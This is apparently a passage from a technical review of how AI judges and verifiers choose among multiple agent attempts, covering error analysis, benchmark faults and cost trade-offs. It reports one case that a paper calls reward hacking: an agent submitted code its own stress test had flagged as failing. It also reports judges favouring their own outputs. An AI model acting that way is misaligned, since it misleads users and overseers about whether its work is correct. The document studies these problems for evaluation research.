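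The scoring rule also favours Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counts as solved if *any* attempt tied for first place is correct, so a tie between a correct attempt and a wrong one earns full credit. An operator who had to submit one of the two and picked at random would be wrong half the time. If ten of the 30 successes were such ties, picking at random would give 25 correct submissions on average, about the same as the rival method's 24.

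The paper doesn't report how many ties there were, and it describes its tie-breaking rule in two ways. The main text ranks tied attempts by how few optional conditions they violate, and the appendix ranks them by the share of conditions verified. The paper's account of the system's mistakes fits the appendix better. Neither version can separate two attempts that are both Verified, because each has passed every check. The rival's scores are much finer-grained, so it has fewer ties and gains less from this rule.

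Sun, Chen and colleagues also argue that the rival's scores are too close together to be reliable. All 180 scores on the mixed tasks fall between 0.346 and 0.625, and 77% are between 0.45 and 0.55. The paper doesn't define these scores, but they look like the average preferences that decide Kwok and colleagues' tournament. The formula for those preferences limits them to between about 0.27 and 0.73.

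If so, we can learn little about the judge from the clustering. An average preference of 0.55 would mean an attempt beat its opponents by nearly four points on the 20-level scale. The median gap between the top two attempts, 0.049, would be a lead of three or four points. A better reason for concern is that the gap was below 0.02 on 14 of the 36 tasks, which would be a lead of about one point.

### Six mistakes, and what a stronger model fixed

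The system failed on six of the 36 mixed tasks, for three reasons:

- On two tasks, it verified a wrong attempt because it used the agent's own output as the standard. In `db-wal-recovery`, for example, it checked the recovered data against a database that the agent itself had repaired.
- On two tasks, it read an instruction too literally and refuted the only correct attempt. In `video-processing`, the instructions named three permitted libraries, and the system rejected a program because it also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python.
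- On two tasks, it couldn't run the decisive check. One of them required an image segmentation model that didn't work in the verifier's sandbox. Every attempt came out as Unverified, and the tie-break favoured a wrong one.

Sun, Chen and colleagues repeated some of the failed cases with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra. It corrected two of Luna's errors on `mteb-retrieve`, a task that asks for the document ranked fifth in similarity to a query. Luna had verified a wrong answer by relying on the ranking in the agent's log. Terra didn't treat the log as proof that the ranking was right and gave the answer only a Partial verdict. Luna had also refuted a correct attempt because a damaged log didn't show a library's version number. Terra found other evidence of the version and verified the attempt. With both corrections, the system ranked a correct attempt first.

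Terra still made the same mistakes as Luna on `db-wal-recovery` and `video-processing`. A stronger model seems better at finding and weighing evidence, but it can misjudge what the task requires, and running more checks doesn't help if they test the wrong thing.

### A correct attempt that fails its own specification

On the task `largest-eigenval`, the verifier found a fault that the benchmark's tests had missed. The task asks for a fast program that finds the eigenvector of a small matrix A with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. An eigenvector v is a direction that A only stretches, so that Av = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. The two sides of this equation must agree within a small tolerance.

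For a 2×2 matrix with a and b in the top row, one attempt used the formula

$$v = (b,\; \lambda - a)$$

This is correct in exact arithmetic. But a computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so if a is enormous and λ differs from it by less than one, the program calculates the difference as exactly zero. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which this happens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -5.4\times10^{23} & -5.4\times10^{23} \\ -0.53 & 0.93 \end{pmatrix}$$

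The program returns the vector (−1, 0). Multiplying it by A gives 0.53 in the second position, while multiplying it by λ gives 0, so the equation fails. NumPy's standard routine handles the same matrix correctly.

The attempt passed because the benchmark's correctness tests use one ordinary random matrix of each size and its speed test doesn't check the answers. The verifier refuted the attempt with a matrix, which it saved so that anyone can rerun the check.

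Sun, Chen and colleagues call the attempt reward hacking. The agent submitted the code even though its own stress test had reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix. But this looks more like a neglected numerical bug than a trick to fool the tests, and many users would never encounter such a matrix. The case also shows that benchmark scores can penalize a strict verifier for following the written task. The task as written justifies rejecting this attempt, but doing so can only lower the verifier's score, because the benchmark counts the attempt as correct.

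### What the checks cost

Agent-as-a-Verifier takes tens of minutes to check an attempt that took about three minutes and cost $0.02. Kwok and colleagues' method needs about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that behaviour narratives cost $0.11 per task to write and $0.03 to judge, compared with $0.72 for a single attempt.

The slower checks may be more useful while the agent is still working, because it can then correct the faults they reveal. Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this on 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, with one run per task. The agent solved 73 tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. It solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and six only without it. If the verifier made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur about 3% of the time. But the runs with the verifier took roughly ten times as long, and the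 researchers didn't test what the agent could have done with the extra time and no verifier.

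## When and why do verifiers fail to pick the best attempt?

Some of a verifier's mistakes are inconsistent, so judging the same attempts again may give the correct result, but others recur however many times it judges. Buvanesh and colleagues measured how much of each kind of error remains when a model judges its own solutions many times.

### Splitting the error in two

Take one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. Let p be the chance that the judge misranks them, by scoring the incorrect one at least as high as the correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this chance into two parts:

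$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

They count p² as systematic error (squared bias) and p(1−p) as random error (variance).

- If p is 0.5, the judge is in effect guessing, and the error splits evenly into 0.25 systematic and 0.25 random.
- If p is 0.9, the judge nearly always prefers the incorrect solution. The systematic part is 0.81 and the random part only 0.09.

When p is 0.1, the judge is just as consistent, so the random part is also 0.09, but the systematic part is only 0.01. The average of p over all such pairs is the judge's *ranking error*. To estimate it, Buvanesh and colleagues ran the whole scoring procedure 20 times and counted how often it ranked each pair incorrectly.

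Ties count as errors here, so a judge that always gives both solutions full marks has a p of 1, and all of that error is systematic. An operator who broke the ties by flipping a coin would still choose correctly half the time.

The split also depends on how many judgements go into each score. Suppose the scores vary randomly, and the average gap between the two solutions is half the standard deviation of the gap in a single judgement. If the scores follow normal curves, averaging changes the error like this:

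| Judgements averaged | Correct solution ahead on average: p | Systematic + random | Incorrect solution ahead on average: p | Systematic + random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 + 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.48 + 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.03 + 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.71 + 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 + 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 + 0.02 |

Averaging repeated judgments makes the judge more consistent, so if it leans towards the incorrect solution, it becomes consistently wrong. The error rate usually falls at first and then levels off because the early repeats settle pairs in which the correct solution was slightly ahead, while the pairs that the judge gets wrong on average remain.

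### What repeated judging leaves behind

Buvanesh and colleagues measured random and systematic error in their tests of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, with solutions scored in random groups of four. From the 10th to the 20th round of scoring, random error fell by 19% to 28%, while systematic error changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, systematic error made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. They estimate, by extrapolating the decline in random error, that this share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

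That estimate is less informative than it sounds. With unlimited averaging, almost any judge would rank each pair the same way every time, so nearly all of its remaining error would be systematic, even if it made very few mistakes. The size of the remaining error matters more, and after 20 rounds Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of pairs in mathematics and 23% in programming.

The effect on selection was large. On average, across the two models and three kinds of problem, selection accuracy was 14.3 percentage points below pass@128. A stronger model also had this difficulty on agent tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task and judged them itself, selection accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, a gap of roughly eight of the 89 tasks. More judging kept reducing random error but not systematic error. The judge compared summaries of the attempts,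 so some of the systematic error may come from details the summaries left out, which more judging could not recover.

### Why the gap widens as the pool grows

When Buvanesh and colleagues used the V1 tournament to pick a solution, the gap between pass@N and selection accuracy grew as they added solutions to the pool. At each pool size, they ran the tournament until its accuracy stopped improving, so too little judging doesn't explain the gap.

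A more likely explanation is that the extra problems with a correct solution in a larger pool are mostly ones the model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution is 8% with eight tries and 72% with 128. But the pool of 128 would then contain only one or two correct solutions and about 127 wrong ones. Under the normal-curve assumption used earlier, a verifier with 78% pairwise accuracy would pick a lone correct solution out of 128 about 8% of the time. That is ten times the rate of a random pick, but every such problem counts as solved in pass@128.

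Wrong solutions can do more damage when a system merges old solutions into new ones instead of choosing among them. In Recursive Self-Aggregation, a model repeatedly reads random subsets of a pool of solutions and tries to write better ones. Buvanesh and colleagues ran this method with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 solutions used about 16 times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points.

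On one problem, 5.8% of the initial 128 responses tried to call a tool, which the benchmark doesn't allow. By the end, 40% did, because the model had copied the tool calls from the responses it read. When a judge removed the lower-scoring half of the pool after every round, these responses almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. A judge that often misses the best solution can therefore still help by removing bad ones.

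### Preference for its own work

Buvanesh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models acting as judges favoured their own outputs. They suggest that this preference adds to systematic error, but they didn't measure it separately.

In ordinary self-verification, a model judges only its own attempts, so a general preference for its own work can't change how it ranks them. The preference can make it too generous to all of them, which leads to more ties at the top of the scale and more wrong attempts that pass a yes/no check. When attempts come from several models, the preference can distort the ranking too. In Kwok and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Verified, for example, a Gemini model chose among attempts by Claude, Gemini and MiniMax models. The published totals don't show whether it favoured the Gemini attempts.

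To check a judge for self-preference, an operator can give it pairs of attempts that are both correct or both wrong, with one from the judge's own model and one from a different model. If the judge picks its own model's attempt much more often than other judges do on the same pairs, self-preference is a likely cause. The simplest remedy is to use a judge model that produced none of the attempts.

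### Mistakes shared by the generator and the judge

A judge can also approve a wrong solution because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the solution. In the HMMT problem described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B failed to detect its own faulty assumption when it judged a solution alone, but usually detected it when judging the solution alongside others.

Another remedy is to change the judge. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues had other models judge solutions by Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows the results after 20 rounds of scoring.

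| Judge | Mathematics: pairs misranked | Mathematics: correct choice | Programming: pairs misranked | Programming: correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B itself | 17% | 67.6% | 23% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7% | 75.0% | 13% | 71.6% |

Much of this improvement probably comes from GPT-OSS-20B being more capable, rather than from its belonging to a different model family. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the generator, also made fewer systematic errors and better choices than the generator did. Changing the model family without gaining capability achieved little. Gemma-4-E4B, which comes from another company, had almost the same systematic error on programming as Qwen3.5-4B (0.17 compared with 0.18).

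The Gemma and Qwen judges made some different mistakes. On 6.2% of programming pairs, only the Qwen judge was right, and on 7.7%, only the Gemma judge was. The Qwen judge was wrong on 23% of programming pairs in total, so both judges must have been wrong on roughly 15%. If their mistakes were independent, that figure would be about 5%. Combining the two judges could correct some of the mistakes that only one of them makes, but the 15% would remain. Those pairs need different evidence, such as the result of running both programs.

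Polished or confident presentation can also raise a judge's score without making the work any better.

### Judging work that no test can check

Comparing attempts side by side helps most when one reveals a fault in the other, for example by reaching a different answer or including a check the other lacks. Research proposals offer fewer such clues because nobody has run the experiments yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such proposals as experienced researchers do.

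Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which describe experiments in AI safety. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

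The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest. Guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. This comparison is rough because each score averages over several versions of the prompt. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning is better evidence that it has some ability.

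Showing Fable 5 both proposals together barely improved its agreement with the researcher. Its choice matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the higher score when it scored each proposal separately.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

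Fable 5 did worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation doesn't cover. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would score that low less than 2% of the time, so the errors look systematic.

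Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. The judge models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Their explanations relied on the question in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same one, and in 5% when they didn't. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. Poor results on these pairs are worrying because best-of-n always compares attempts at the same task. However, meeting the request is a large part of being correct on most agent tasks, so focusing on it would do less harm there.

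The researchers often disagreed with each other too, and before the discussions their preferences matched only 53% of the time. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what matters in a proposal. More careful reading can fix a misreading, but when people value different things, there may be no single right answer for a verifier to find. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 made a considered judgement. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

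Models did much better on a benchmark that let them see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Comparing this result with Baig and colleagues' doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two benchmarks test different skills and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in their study. The difference is consistent with the results on software, where verifiers choose better when they can run tests.

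### When the benchmark is wrong

Some apparent verifier mistakes are really grading mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of them tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
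| Tests require details of the code that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the issue describes one fault in a SymPy function, but the tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

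The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks. But OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 solved only sometimes or never, and the fault rate is probably much lower among tasks that models solve reliably. Choosing among attempts can make a difference only on tasks that an agent solves sometimes, so the faults are probably concentrated in the tasks that matter most for studies of verifiers.

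Suppose an agent writes five good patches for the pylint task, but only one happens to use the name `get_annotation`. The benchmark counts only that patch as correct. A verifier that judges the code perfectly would rate all five about the same, so it would pick the one counted as correct about a fifth of the time. The benchmark would record a verifier failure the rest of the time.

A few such tasks can account for much of a benchmark's headroom. Suppose 10% of tasks have a hidden requirement like this, and each attempt has a 20% chance of meeting it by luck. On those tasks, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 67%. This adds 4.7 points to the headroom of the whole benchmark, and better judgement of the code can't recover any of them. For comparison, the total headroom over the average attempt was 8.3 points in Kwok and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Verified. So the share of headroom that a verifier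 recovers can understate how well it judges code.

When tests check too little, an incomplete fix can pass along with a complete one. The benchmark then counts the task as solved whichever fix the verifier chooses, so choosing the complete one doesn't raise the verifier's score. A verifier that rejects the incomplete fix also appears to have rejected a correct attempt.

Moving to a newer benchmark hasn't solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers named tests that check too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give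 a score of only about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

Memorised solutions can also make a verifier look better on SWE-bench Verified than it would be on a new bug. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of the benchmark's tasks or their human fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them shows that it remembered, from Django's release notes, a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue didn't clearly specify. A judge with the same knowledge could recognise the patch closest to the human fix without working out whether it is correct. OpenAI didn't test how the models judged patches, so the size of this effect is unknown.

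## How should a fixed budget be divided between attempts and judging?

Another attempt and another round of judging both cost money, so an operator with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. With N attempts at a cost of c_a each and J judging calls at a cost of c_j each, the total cost is

$$C = N c_a + J c_j$$

The number of judging calls, J, depends on the tournament schedule and ranges from 15 to 120 for 16 attempts. The cost of a call relative to an attempt varies even more. A call costs about as much as an attempt at a short program, but may cost only a few hundredths as much as a long agent run.

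### Two worked cases

Suppose the same model makes the attempts and judges them. Each token it writes costs five times as much as a token it reads, and rereading text that the provider has cached costs a fifth of the normal reading price.

In a programming contest, the model reads a 500-token problem and writes 5,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, that end in a 1,000-token program. This costs as much as reading 25,500 tokens. To compare two programs, the judge reads 2,500 tokens and writes 5,000 tokens of analysis, which costs as much as reading 27,500. One comparison therefore costs slightly more than another attempt.

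Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and its log grows to 100,000 tokens, 30,000 of which it wrote. The model rereads the log at every step, so it processes about 5 million tokens, nearly all of them cached. The attempt costs as much as reading 1.23 million tokens at full price. Comparing two full logs costs as much as reading 226,000 tokens at that price, while comparing two 1,500-token summaries costs as much as reading 29,000. Writing each summary adds the equivalent of 27,500 tokens if the log is still cached.

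The table shows the cost of comparing every pair among five attempts, measured in attempts.

| What the judge compares | One comparison | All ten comparisons | Judging as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programs | 1.08 | 10.8 | 68% |
| Full agent logs | 0.18 | 1.8 | 27% |
| Summaries of agent logs | 0.02 | 0.35, including the summaries | 6% |

For the contest, the money spent on judging would have bought almost 11 more programs. For the agent, comparing summaries of every pair of attempts costs about a third as much as one attempt, so comparing fewer pairs would save little. But with the 24 judgements per pair that Kwok and colleagues use, even comparing summaries would cost as much as 5.7 attempts, unless a cheaper model did the judging.

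### What real systems pay

How judging compares with generation in published token counts can depend on whether the counts include tokens again each time a model rereads them. For the agent that Han and colleagues studied, choosing among 16 attempts took more tokens than generating them. Each critic call used about 52,000 tokens, and writing new tests took another 244,000 per task. But their figure for generation, about 850,000 tokens, apparently counts each token only once, because it averages 53,000 per attempt, which is about the length of one log.

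*FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software agents, includes reread tokens in its count. Its untrained agent made up to five attempts per task, stopping at the first success, and used 8.22 million tokens per task, or at least 1.6 million per attempt. The two agents differ, but when reread tokens are counted, a critic that reads a finished log once adds little to the total. The actual cost falls between what the two counts imply, because cached tokens are cheaper than new ones but not free.

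In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured the cost at market prices, including cached input. They ran the agent three times on each SWE-bench Verified task and chose among the attempts with Kwok and colleagues' method, using the agent's own model as the judge.

| Agent's model | Cost, in attempts | One attempt | After selection | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.50 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
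| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.19 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% |

Judging cost as much as half an attempt in one case and 1.2 attempts in the other. With MiniMax-M2.7, the operator would have paid three and a half times as much to recover about 6% of the headroom. More attempts with that model would probably add little without a better judge.

### Planning from a labelled sample

Spending more on judging helps only if repeated judgements correct each other's mistakes. Suppose an attempt costs 1, a judging call costs 0.25 and the budget is 20. The operator asks the judge about each attempt k times, takes the majority verdict, and submits one of the accepted attempts at random. The budget then covers 20/(1 + 0.25k) attempts, rounded down. The table uses the earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones, on a task that the agent solves 30% of the time.

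| Calls per attempt | Attempts | Success if errors are independent | Success if every call repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 11 | 79% | 66% |
| 9 | 6 | 86% | 63% |

Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that works out which situation an operator is in. It needs the budget, the price of an attempt and of a judging call, and a pilot, which is a set of tasks with several attempts each, the verifier's verdicts and the correct labels. It then predicts the success rate of every affordable plan and picks the highest. The prediction allows for three kinds of correlation:

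- Tasks differ in difficulty, so SPLIT estimates how success rates are spread across tasks instead of using the average.
- Different models tend to fail on the same tasks. For one pair of models on mathematics problems, assuming independent failures predicted a gain of 5 points from mixing them. SPLIT predicted 2.4, and the actual gain was 1.6.
- A judge that accepts a wrong attempt once will probably accept it again, so SPLIT gives each attempt its own chance of acceptance.

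The model also gives an exact condition for when extra calls do harm. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and incorrect attempts that a majority of k calls accepts. With many attempts, k calls lead to worse choices than one call if

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Iyengar tested this on mathematics and science questions, drawing each call at random from eight language model judges. On the mathematics set MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones (a factor of 1.03), and the success rate barely changed. On the science set GPQA, the same increase in calls lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers and raised it for correct ones, and the success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four solutions and 4.8 with 64.

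Those gains were measured without counting the extra judging calls against the budget. When each call counted as much as a new solution, always using nine calls on GPQA was 3.8 points worse than the best plan, and always using one was 2.6 points worse. SPLIT came within 0.1 points of the best plan on both GPQA and MATH-500. The pilot was therefore worth running on GPQA, but on MATH-500, always using one call would have lost only 0.1 points.

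The evidence on agents is weaker. Iyengar took 22 attempts at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the R2E-Gym data, along with its critic's scores. SPLIT used half of the tasks to learn what minimum score to require on the other half, for pools of one to 16 attempts. It set no minimum for one attempt, a low one for two and a stricter one for four or more. On average, its best version came within 0.33 points of the best choice in hindsight, while a fixed minimum of 0.5 was 2.6 points below that choice. But with at least two attempts, submitting the highest-scoring one beat every minimum score, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. The test also fixed the number of attempts in advance, so it doesn't show how well SPLIT divides a budget between attempts and judging for agents.

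A second agent test treated 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench as 175 attempts at each task. The systems had no common verifier to choose among them, so the test covered only forecasts of pass@N. SPLIT's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for a simple power-law curve, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a small pilot contained only the oldest systems, every method's forecasts were far too low, because later systems were much stronger. An operator who changes the agent therefore needs a new pilot.

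### Small scorers combined with voting

A cheaper judge can also leave more of the budget for attempts. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score solutions to mathematics problems. It reads the solution and outputs a number, without writing any analysis. They compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons at length before each verdict. For 32 solutions to a problem from the AIME 2025 contest, the times on one GPU were:

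| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A 32-billion-parameter model writes the solutions | 24 minutes |
| The small model scores them | 1.7 seconds |
| Heimdall judges each one twice | 57 minutes |

The solution that the small model scored highest was correct 60.8% of the time, while majority voting reached 66.6%. Weighted voting, which combines the two methods, reached 68.8%. It adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer and submits the answer with the highest total. If three solutions that answer 12 score 0.4 each and one that answers 15 scores 0.9, then 12 wins by 1.2 to 0.9. A variant that penalises answers with few supporters reached 69.1%. The lead over plain voting is less than one of the contest's 30 problems, but the combination also came out ahead on two other mathematics sets and GPQA.

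At equal running time, the combination beat Heimdall for any budget under 22.5 minutes per problem. It led by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. When time is short, Heimdall has to choose from a small pool that may not contain a correct solution. As the budget grows, new solutions add less, and Heimdall's more careful judging becomes the better use of the time.

These results may not carry over to agents, because all four test sets consist of questions with short answers, which a system can match and count. Weighted voting on patches would need another way to group them, such as by the tests they pass. A critic that judges agent attempts also has far more to read than one that judges written solutions.

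### Choosing during the run

When a web agent's actions can't be undone, the system can sample several possible next actions at each step of a single attempt and carry out only one. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* with the open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step, a second model call grouped actions that meant the same thing, and a majority vote then chose the action.

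| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite: success | WebArena-Lite: tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Online-Mind2Web: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, using ten times the tokens raised the score by 4.4 points. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks take 17 steps on average, the agent did steadily worse as the number of votes increased. Lee and colleagues suggest that votes were split between similar actions with different wording. Another possible reason is that a larger vote more reliably selects the model's most common choice, so when that choice is wrong, the agent is less likely to get past the step by luck.

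With five sampled actions per step, replacing the vote with an arbiter raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. The arbiter is another call to the same model that compares the sampled actions. It sometimes overruled a vote that was clearly right. In a task to find meat substitutes in an online grocery, nine of ten votes were for scrolling down to the right category, but the arbiter chose to open "Pantry Staples" and the task failed. The agent succeeded in 35.0% of tasks in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority, compared with 46.9% of the others, although harder tasks may lead to more overruling.

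Lee and colleagues' adaptive method, CATTS, calls the arbiter only when the vote is close. One version measures uncertainty as

$$U = 1 - (p_1 - p_2)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two most popular actions. A vote of nine to one gives U = 0.2, and a vote of three to two gives 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent follows the vote in the first case and asks the arbiter in the second. Another version uses the entropy of the votes, which measures how widely they are spread.

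With five actions per step, the best setting reached 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues picked the best threshold using the test tasks. On WebArena-Lite, the thresholds just below and above the best one gave 45.5% and 44.2%, and the average over all settings was 45.6%, still 2.4 points above the best result for voting. The Online-Mind2Web results come from single runs that a language model graded.

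CATTS saves little on sampling because it still draws five actions at every step. It used 405,000 tokens per task on WebArena-Lite, enough for four complete attempts that sample one action per step. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether choosing among four such attempts would do better. An operator needs that comparison when a task is safe to repeat.

Zou and colleagues also save on sampling. Their 4-billion-parameter verifier scores each action the coding agent proposes, and the system samples alternatives only if the score is low, which happened on fewer than 4% of steps. MiniMax-M2.7's success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 9% higher cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 13% higher cost. Comparing actions at every step cost two to four times as much as a plain attempt and did no better. The reported costs exclude the verifier, even though it runs at every step. The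 gains are eight or nine tasks out of 500, and results varied by about a point between runs, so the low cost is better established than the size of the benefit.

An operator can also decide after each attempt whether to make another. In *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), a model reads the solutions so far and either requests another or writes the final answer. On LiveCodeBench contest problems, this raised accuracy from 77.1% to 82.3%, at $0.53 per problem. When a separate model call wrote the final answer, the cost rose to $0.72 per problem and accuracy was 80.6%.

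### What to measure first

A pilot of perhaps 50 tasks, with five attempts each and all outcomes known, is enough for a rough plan. The first step is to calculate the headroom (pass@k minus pass@1) for pools of two to five attempts. If pass@1 is 60% and pass@5 is 68%, a selector that recovers 40% of the headroom gains about three points for at least five times the cost of a single attempt. A better agent might provide the same gain for less money.

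The false positive rate determines how much a larger pool can help. If the verifier accepts 20 of 100 incorrect attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 13% to 29%. For the verifier in the earlier example, on a task that the agent solves 30% of the time, this means the maximum success rate could be anywhere from 57% to 75%. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests, because attempts at the same task tend to share mistakes. Adding tasks to the pilot therefore reduces the uncertainty more than adding attempts at the same tasks.

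Ties matter only when a correct and an incorrect attempt share the top score. If this happens often, finer scores or a test that separates the tied attempts will probably help more than generating more attempts.

The operator should have the judge compare the same pairs twice, with the attempts in each pair shown in the same order, and measure how often its verdicts agree. If a judge is right 78% of the time and its errors are purely random, the verdicts will agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). At that level, more calls per pair are worth buying. If the verdicts agree 95% of the time, most of the mistakes are systematic, and the money is better spent on a different judge or on running the code.
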